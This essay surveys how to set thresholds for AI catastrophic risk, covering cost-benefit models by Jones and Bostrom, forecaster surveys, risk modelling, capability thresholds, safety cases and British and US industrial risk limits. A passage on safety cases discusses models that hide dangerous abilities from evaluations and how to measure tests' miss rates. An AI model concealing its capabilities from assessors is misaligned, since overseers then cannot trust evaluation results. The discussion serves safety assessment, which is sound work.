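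*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that society will develop AI despite the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's baseline case, the extinction risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or spending did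 little to reduce it.

None of this gives any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting people in the distant future. A risk estimate can be low enough for AI development to pass a cost-benefit test and still high enough to justify large spending on making AI safer. Once a developer passes an exclusion test, the test gives no reason to reduce the risk further.

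### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

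His simplest calculation considers only people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now would raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone, so any x below 97% would qualify. If superintelligence would extend life only from 40 remaining years to 60, the limit falls to 33%.

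The 97% applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting may be better. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that it is worth waiting until the risk falls to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The formula again gives a maximum acceptable risk of 97% if research makes no progress, but 19% if research reduces the risk by 10% a year and 3.4% if it halves the risk every year. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on what another year of research would achieve. A system that starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.9 years if it halves every year.

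The other assumptions also affect the results. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lowers the limit without research progress from 97% to 44%. In a more complicated version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once a superintelligent system exists and researchers can study it. The best policy is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

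Bostrom also considers safety tests in which a system's chance of passing depends on how dangerous it is. These tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so they could not show that the risk is below a low limit, as an exclusion test would require. They are still useful in his expected-value model, because each result changes the estimated risk and so helps to decide whether to launch or wait.

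Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that, all things considered, he would not endorse its focus on existing people, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. Critics worry that people will quote the 97% without the qualifications. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

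### When the mean is stricter than the upper bound

The 95% upper bound does not reflect how high the risk is in the remaining 5% of cases, so the mean can exceed it, as it does with very wide lognormal uncertainty. Suppose assessors think there is a 96% chance that an AI system poses no risk of escaping human control, and a 4% chance that the risk is one in ten. The 95% credible bound is zero, so the system passes an exclusion test whatever the limit. The mean risk is 1 in 250, which is 400 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for a loss of control.

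Raising the confidence level to 99% would lead the test to reject this system, but not one with a 0.9% chance of carrying the same one-in-ten risk, even though that system's mean risk would still be 90 times the limit. Because the risk in the ignored cases could be as high as 100%, an exclusion test can guarantee a mean below 1 in 100,000 only if its confidence level is above 99.999%. Supporters of exclusion tests who care about expected harm should either demand very high confidence or also require the mean to be below the limit.

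*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows how much the extremes can matter. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, but added that values well above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded". Weitzman combined 22 studies, allowed for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

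With most risks, an analyst can ignore outcomes beyond some point because they are too unlikely to affect the answer. Weitzman argues that this fails when the distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. If the damage grows faster than its probability falls, each worse outcome adds more to the expected loss than the one before. In his model, the expected benefit of setting aside a little more for the future is infinite unless the analyst limits how bad the end of civilisation would be, and the result then depends mostly on that limit.

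The economist William Nordhaus replied that this holds only under certain conditions, including both a fat tail and strong aversion to risk. The infinite result also doesn't apply to Jones's model, because the probability of extinction cannot exceed 100% and Jones treats extinction as a finite loss. But Weitzman's more modest point still applies: a cost-benefit analysis protects people from catastrophe only if the analyst includes the extreme scenarios, even those with little evidence behind them.

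### Uncertain benefits, unequal exposure and delay

A cost-benefit test requires estimates of the benefits, which are as uncertain as the harms. In Jones's model with γ = 3, assuming that AI halves the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 1.9% to 26.5%, but nobody knows whether it will. The size of this effect depends on the model's other assumptions. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and very little discounting of the future, the medical gains raise the acceptable risk from 3% to 91%. A company that makes its own risk-benefit determination, as Anthropic has done, can get the answer it wants by adjusting its estimates of either the harms or the benefits.

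An exclusion test still requires a judgement about benefits, because someone has to choose the limit. A limit of one in a hundred million makes sense only if the benefits of going ahead sooner are small compared with the harm, but readers can't tell from the number how its supporters reached that view. An exclusion test does stop a developer from excusing a high risk by promising larger benefits, which matters most when the developer writes the assessment.

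The second objection is that the people who gain from AI are not always the people it endangers. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people and so might accept more risk. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about the old and the sick, who may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. Developers' interests also differ. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

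Adding up life-years hides these conflicts. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Then killing 96% of people so that the other 4% can live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Few people would agree to this, and Bostrom discusses the distribution of risks and benefits separately. Governments can sometimes compensate people who lose out from a policy, but not those who die from it. Giving extra weight to the worst-off does not resolve the conflicts either, since Bostrom argues that it favours launching sooner.

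The third objection is that a delay only postpones most of AI's benefits, whereas extinction is permanent. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety research can still reduce the risk, and his cutoffs apply once it no longer can. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to allow for a pause and for economic growth without AI, and found that both weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

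Bostrom answers that delay does destroy the benefits for anyone who dies in the meantime. This is correct, but his formula overstates how many people die. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives the right average life expectancy but is too high for the next few years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, using this lower death rate cuts the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%.

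The case for waiting is much stronger if future generations count. A ten-year delay would do them little harm, while extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom leaves them out of his 2026 calculations, but in 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays made extinction less likely.

These calculations all assume that people use the delay to make AI safer. Bostrom lists ways a pause could fail to do so or make things worse. Development could move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes, or faster chips could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Someone who defends a delay on cost-benefit grounds has to estimate these risks too, and the evidence about them is no better than the evidence about AI itself.

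## The case that AI risk cannot yet be given a reliable number

Some researchers think nobody can yet estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to compare it with a threshold. People in the AI industry often quote a *p(doom)*, their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine this probability, and "doom" means human extinction to some people and something broader to others.

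Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, make the case in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object when governments impose burdens on people, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, because of a probability that nobody can justify to those people. They don't mind forecasting as research, or companies using forecasts privately.

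### No reference class, theory or track record

Most risk estimates come from past cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class* for a new customer. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. AI's own record is not much more useful. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about.

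A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has hit a human civilisation hard enough to end it, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and destroy agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and politics. Some researchers have used the human brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, but that estimate doesn't show whether people could control such an AI.

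A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory can still point to a record of accurate predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

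These numbers overstate the problem because they assume that the two forecasters predict different events and that the assessor scores all of their predictions together. An assessor could instead score only the events given a 1% chance. If those events really had a one-in-a-million chance, the assessor could detect the error after about 300 of them, because 300 independent events with a 1% chance would all fail to happen only 5% of the time (the rule of three again). The reference class is a more serious problem, since someone who is good at predicting bank failures or storms may have no special insight into AI.

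In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to the essay, arguing in part that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects. They disagree with Hickman about whether forecasts of long-run or unique events should inform policy too.

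Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule also penalises forecasters infinitely for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, but barely penalises them for overestimating a rare event. A forecaster who finds a wide range of values plausible therefore has a reason to report one near the top. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside most reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their figures.

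The choice of test sets the burden of proof, which largely determines the conclusion. A government that needs a reliable estimate before it restricts AI will not act if there isn't one. Under an exclusion test, which requires the risk to be ruled out, the same lack of knowledge stops the developer. Unreliable numbers therefore undermine the best-estimate and cost-benefit tests more than the exclusion test. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

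### Expert surveys and forecasts

The best evidence for sceptics of AI risk estimates is how much forecasters disagree. In 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, and they spent months trying to persuade each other. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them said 1% or more. Few people changed their minds, despite financial rewards for persuading others.

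In the survey Jones cites, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the questions were framed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey used four wordings and that the median was the same for all but one. That is a reasonable defence of the wording, but it doesn't address the complaint that researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

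The newest forecasts come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. It counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by that year.

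The table compares these answers with a threshold of 1%. A panel's median sets a minimum for its mean. For example, if half the panel says 10% or more, the mean is at least 5%, even if everyone else says zero. Quartiles give a better minimum in the same way.

| Group and question | Median | Mean | 95th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38%: passes | at least 0.3%: unclear | at least 1%: fails |
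| 2022 AI experts, extinction by 2100 | 3%: fails | at least 3.8%: fails | at least 12%: fails |
| 2023 AI researchers, extinction or similar | 5% or 10%: fails | above 10%: fails | at least 5%: fails |
| 2026 experts, slow progress, catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08%: passes | unclear | unclear |
| 2026 experts, slow progress, catastrophe by 2100 | 2%: fails | at least 1%: fails | at least 2%: fails |
| 2026 experts, rapid progress, catastrophe by 2030 | 1%: at the limit | at least 0.5%: unclear | at least 1%: fails |
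| 2026 experts, rapid progress, catastrophe by 2100 | 10%: fails | at least 5%: fails | at least 10%: fails |

The choice of statistic matters most for the superforecasters, whose estimates pass on the median and fail on the 95th percentile. Their mean could pass or fail, since it would reach 1% if one in twenty of them said 20%. The other groups' estimates of the risk by 2100 fail on every statistic. An official who wanted a particular result could get it more easily by choosing the panel than by choosing the statistic.

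The 95th percentile of a panel's answers is also a poor substitute for an upper bound on the risk. It measures how much experts disagree, and experts can agree and still be wrong. Each answer may also be an average over several possible levels of risk. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI poses no danger and a 10% chance that it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe should answer 2%. If everyone on a panel thought this way, the 95th percentile would be 2%, even though each of them sees a 10% chance that the risk is 20%. To apply an exclusion test, a regulator would have to ask experts how high the risk might be, as well as how likely the catastrophe is.

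Forecasts also depend on how forecasters expect others to respond to the danger. Some members of the 2026 panel thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of the population. If a forecast is low because the forecaster expects strict safeguards, a government can't use it to argue that safeguards are unnecessary.

Definitions can matter as much as the choice of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 types of AI risk anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 types at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Even assuming "pragmatic" safeguards, they put the chance above 5% for every type. Under many risk-governance frameworks, a 10% chance over five years would be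 intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

The Delphi study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction. If the study's 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The two results may be compatible, because the Delphi categories overlap and include gradual harms such as unemployment. Still, the public would get a very different impression of the risk depending on which result a regulator quoted.

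### Building an estimate from smaller parts

Researchers who model AI risk quantitatively divide a route to disaster into parts, estimate each part from the best available evidence, and combine the results, to avoid guessing the final probability in one step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The modellers first choose representative scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking small companies with ransomware. For each one, they estimate how often people attempt the attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does.

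The modellers start with historical data to estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how a model's score on a benchmark, such as a set of hacking challenges, would change each part of that estimate. They sometimes also use language models to simulate experts. A computer draws values at random from the range of plausible estimates for each part, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a probability distribution for the harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that SaferAI's researchers have applied the method to nine types of cyberattack.

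A simplified example shows how such a risk model produces an interval. Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a four-step attack, and that the median estimate of the chance of success is 10% for each step. An attempt then succeeds 1 time in 10,000, so the annual risk is 0.5%. An AI model that raised the chance of success at each step from 10% to 15% would multiply that risk by about five.

Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each step's chance of success without AI is between 5% and 20%, and that their uncertainty is lognormal. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90% interval for the annual risk is 0.125% to 2%. If all the errors go in the same direction, the interval is about 0.03% to 8%.

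| Errors in the four estimates | Median | Mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.5% | 2.1% | 8% |

With a threshold of 1%, the median passes and the upper bound fails in both cases, but the mean passes only if the errors are independent. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

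Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, tried to model the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and got a best estimate of about 1.6%. He argues that means are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several factors of ten, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. This helps someone who wants to know which kind of world is most likely, but an exclusion test and the expected harm both depend on the less likely worlds in which the risk is higher.

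The Forecasting Research Institute has also linked test results to expert judgement in a study of AI-enabled biological risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models achieved certain results in evaluations. The study's 95% confidence intervals are for the median expert's answer. Surveying more experts would narrow the intervals without making anyone more certain about epidemics, so their upper ends can't serve as upper bounds on the risk.

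Jackson and colleagues list the remaining gaps in risk modelling, based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. Benchmarks can show that an AI model has an ability, but they are poor evidence of how often people would use it to cause harm. Most risk models describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Language models used in place of experts may share the blind spots of the systems they are assessing. There is no good way to check the final estimate, because the catastrophes haven't happened. The workshop participants suggested testing individual parts of a risk model, for example against uplift trials, and comparing several risk models built on different assumptions.

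Missing scenarios are an especially serious problem for an exclusion test. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may produce only lower bounds, because they cover a fraction of the ways AI could cause harm, whereas setting thresholds and showing that a system is safe may require upper bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is unacceptable. If the threshold is 1% and the modelled scenarios alone add up to 3%, the total is too high whatever the remaining scenarios add. But if the modelled scenarios add up to 0.1%, the total could still be above the threshold. These models are therefore more useful for justifying a decision to stop than a decision to go ahead. They can also help a company choose between safeguards, since two models that give different estimates of a risk may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most.

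### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Koessler and colleagues agree that AI risk estimates are unreliable, but think companies should still use them in a limited role. They recommend that a company first choose a risk threshold, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. The company uses this model to work out which abilities would push the risk above the threshold, and these become its capability thresholds. When it later decides whether to release a system, it mainly tests for those abilities instead of estimating the risk from scratch.

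A model's capabilities are easier to measure than its risks, which also depend on how many people want to cause harm, how competent they are and how well society is prepared. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence about possible attackers, so neither has all the information needed for a good estimate of risk. A capability test requires much less of this information.

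The uncertainty still affects where the company sets the capability threshold. Suppose a company will accept an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the annual risk of a biological attack. It estimates that a model able to correct a beginner's laboratory mistakes would add 0.004 points on average, with an upper bound of 0.03. The company can release the model without extra safeguards if it uses the mean, but must add them if it uses the upper bound. Koessler and colleagues would let the company depart from the risk estimate if it has good reason to think the estimate is unreliable, or if the ability has large benefits. With estimates this uncertain, a company could almost always find good reason to think them unreliable.

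Companies have mostly set capability thresholds without basing them on numerical risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues argue that these capability thresholds mainly reflect whether an ability could lead to harm, and often leave out how likely that harm is. This makes it hard to tell whether the safeguards are proportionate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and other groups have issued guidance meant to connect the thresholds more closely to harm by using risk tiers and models of specific scenarios. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others apply particular safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice requires.

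A *safety case* is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks. The main claim might be that a model will not help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. That claim rests on narrower ones, each of which needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it, so a critic can attack a specific step. Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or produce a probability, but that risk models can supply some of the evidence for them.

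Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. In older industries, a safety case covers a system's whole life, starting with its design. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and testing is only one part of the argument. AI safety cases tend to focus on the decision to release a finished model, and present the model as safe because the developer found no problems at that point. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

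### Probably not capable, or shown not capable

Both capability thresholds and safety cases require someone to decide what a clean test result means. Suppose that assessors think there is a 30% chance that a new model can help a beginner to make a biological weapon. They run a set of tests that would detect this ability in 80% of the models that have it, and find nothing. The chance that the model has the ability falls from 30% to about 8%:

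(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

If the company only needs to believe that the model is probably not capable, the model passes. It would have passed even before testing, because the 30% estimate was below one half. But the model fails if the company has to rule the ability out with 95% confidence, because these tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. To meet that standard, the company would need tests that miss at most 5% of dangerous models, and evidence that the tests are that sensitive.

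"Our evaluations found no evidence of this ability" is true under either standard. A safety case can make the difference clear by including a separate claim about how often the tests would miss a dangerous model. To support that claim, assessors could train models to have the ability and hide it, then count how many the tests catch. If the tests caught all of 20 such models, the upper bound on the miss rate would still be about 14%. They would have to catch all of about 60 to bring it below 5%. The result would also apply only to models that hide their abilities in similar ways.

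## Where the threshold should lie for a risk everyone shares

Best-estimate and exclusion tests both compare the evidence with a risk threshold, which always has a unit. One in a million could be a person's chance of dying this year, a factory's chance of a fatal explosion, or the chance that a single AI release ends in catastrophe. People who argue about acceptable AI risk often take figures from nuclear power or aviation without checking that the units match. The same AI limit can then look much stricter or much looser than industrial practice.

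### The British scale and the US safety goals

*Reducing risks, protecting people*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. A risk is *unacceptable* if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, or a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. It is *broadly acceptable* if the chance is below 1 in a million a year. Anything in between is *tolerable*, meaning that people put up with the risk for its benefits as long as the operator keeps it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP).

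The test behind ALARP comes from a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. An operator can refuse to adopt a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Nobody has fixed a ratio, but Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation starts from a factor of ten for high risks (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024). At that factor, an operator would have to spend up to £10 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm, and being unable to afford it would not be a sufficient excuse.

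The British scale therefore combines a fixed limit, which applies whatever the benefits, with a cost-benefit test weighted towards safety. An operator who meets the limit must still look for further improvements, which a simple exclusion test would not require. But the scale treats evidence more like a best-estimate test does, because HSE compares its limits with estimated risks and attaches no confidence level to the estimates. Assessors build in caution through their assumptions. For a nuclear site, for example, they calculate the risk to imaginary neighbours whose way of life would give them the highest realistic dose of radiation.

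Few activities come near the upper limits. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, a twentieth of the permitted rate. ALARP affects many more decisions than the limits do. Koessler and colleagues note complaints that it is vague, encourages too much caution and stifles innovation. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the scale. American regulators may go further. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that a draft US rule would drop the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which British regulators regard as essentially the same as ALARP.

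The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its safety goals as a share of the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. When the commission adopted the goals in the 1980s, about 1 in 2,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year. The goals are non-binding policy, and the risk they permit rises if everyday life becomes more dangerous.

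Nuclear regulators also limit the probability of failures that could lead to deaths. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the US limits as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core and one in a million for a large release of radioactivity. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter. Comparing these figures with a person's yearly risk of death requires knowing how many reactors there are, how many people live nearby and how many of them an accident would kill.

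### From one person's risk to everyone's

Suppose a technology gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. That makes 8,000 expected deaths a year, however the deaths are distributed. If they are independent, like electrocutions, about 8,000 people die every year and society continues. If the risk comes from a single event that would kill everyone, most centuries pass without a death, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each century that humanity goes extinct.

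Each person's risk is at the edge of Britain's broadly acceptable region in both cases. At the upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, the shared catastrophe would have about a 1% chance of happening in a century. A limit designed to protect individuals from an unfair share of risk is therefore little help in deciding how much risk a whole population should run together.

HSE acknowledges that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, a risk HSE classes as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, partly because some landlords were endangering tenants to avoid paying for simple safety checks.

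The one-in-a-million threshold also makes less economic sense when everyone is exposed. A regulator can reasonably disregard a risk of that size to a few hundred neighbours of a factory, because reducing it further would achieve little. But at the $10 million per life that US agencies use, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $80 billion, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Many expensive precautions would therefore still be worthwhile.

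### Should one large accident count for more?

British regulators set separate limits for accidents that could kill many people at once. HSE considers it intolerable for an industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more. For nuclear sites, ONR sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 100 or more, and stops pressing for improvements only when the risk is below 1 in 10 million.

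ONR's limit for these large accidents is ten times stricter than its limit for one person's risk. Suppose 100 people live next to a nuclear site and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there, which is ONR's limit for one person. If separate accidents would kill them one at a time, the site just meets the limit. If one accident would kill all 100, its chance of happening each year is also 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit for an accident of that size. The expected number of deaths is one every hundred years in both cases.

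A *frequency-fatality curve*, or FN-curve, extends this approach to accidents of every size. For each number of deaths, N, it shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve goes above the line at any point. On logarithmic axes, a limit line with a slope of −1 requires accidents ten times as deadly to be ten times as rare, while a slope of −2 requires them to be a hundred times as rare.

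Some people favor a steep line because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community that would have survived the same number of separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser would instead count any such harm in the estimate of the damage.

A site can also fail the limit-line test while another with more expected deaths passes. Suppose the line has a slope of −1 and goes through HSE's limit for 50 deaths. Site A has only one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and has a 3 in 10,000 chance each year. It fails, with 0.015 expected deaths a year. Site B could have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with yearly chances of 90, 9 and 1 in 100,000. Its curve never goes above the line, so it passes, although it has 0.028 expected deaths a year and a much worse possible accident. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander criticised limit lines for such inconsistencies in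 1997 and argued for adding up the expected harm instead. HSE accepts that the method has drawbacks, but considers it helpful "if used sensibly".

The case for extra weight is stronger for extinction than for any industrial accident, because nobody would be left to recover. But extending the industrial line to extinction gives absurdly low limits. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 8 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year with a slope of −1, and about 1 in 100 billion billion a year with a slope of −2.

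Whether Russell's limit for losing control of AI, one in a hundred million a year, is strict or loose depends on whether risk is measured per person or by the total number of deaths. If losing control would kill everyone, the limit is 100 times stricter than the risk Britain treats as broadly acceptable for one person, but 8,000 times looser than the extended line with a slope of −1. ONR's rules are a precedent for limiting a shared catastrophe more strictly than a risk to individuals, but the number for AI cannot be taken from industrial limits. HSE based its limit on the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements, and it warns that the limit may not suit even a burst dam.

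The right threshold also depends on how much society gives up by refusing a risk. HSE advises against most new housing near chemical plants if residents would face a risk above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its usual limit for the public. The limit is stricter because society gives up relatively little by refusing permission for unbuilt houses. The same reasoning could justify a stricter limit for future AI systems than for those already in wide use. Jones and Bostrom would reply that society could lose far more by refusing a beneficial AI system than by refusing a housing estate.

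### Adding up over releases

Suppose that regulators accept any AI release with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that companies make 100 releases, each just under the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 1%

Every release passes, but the total risk is about a hundred times the limit. If the risks overlap, for example because the same terrorists would succeed with any of the models or with none, the total could be as low as 1 in 10,000. It can't exceed 1%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

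An exclusion test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the engineer's 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound was about three times the mean. If the evidence for each release were similar, 100 releases, each with an upper bound just under 1 in 10,000, would have a combined mean risk of about 0.3%.

Regulators could instead limit the total risk and divide it up. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for all 100 releases would leave 1 in a million for each, but someone would have to predict the number of releases and share the allowance among competing companies. HSE partly solves this by assessing all of a company's plant on a site together, so the company cannot pass by treating every storage tank as a separate activity. The national total still grows with the number of sites. The United States has about 94 power reactors, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of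 core damage somewhere would be about 0.9% a year.

A single AI model also carries several types of risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies mostly judge each type separately in their frameworks, and often include no method for combining them. Under one established approach, a company may accept a higher risk in one area if it reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. This approach is hard to apply when one risk is financial loss from cyberattacks and another is a biological weapon.

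Philosophers use similar arithmetic against de minimis rules, which allow people to ignore any risk below some small probability. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson present a dilemma in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). If the rule applies to each small risk separately, it can permit an act that is almost certain to kill someone. For example, pollution that gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death kills ten of them on average, and has a 1 in 22,000 chance of killing nobody. But if the rule applies to the total, people must estimate all the small risks before they know which ones they can ignore, which is the work the rule was supposed to save them. Most people lack the time and information to do this.

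A shared catastrophe raises the same problem even if it can happen only once. A developer could split a 1% chance of losing control into 1,000 detailed scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and dismiss them one by one.

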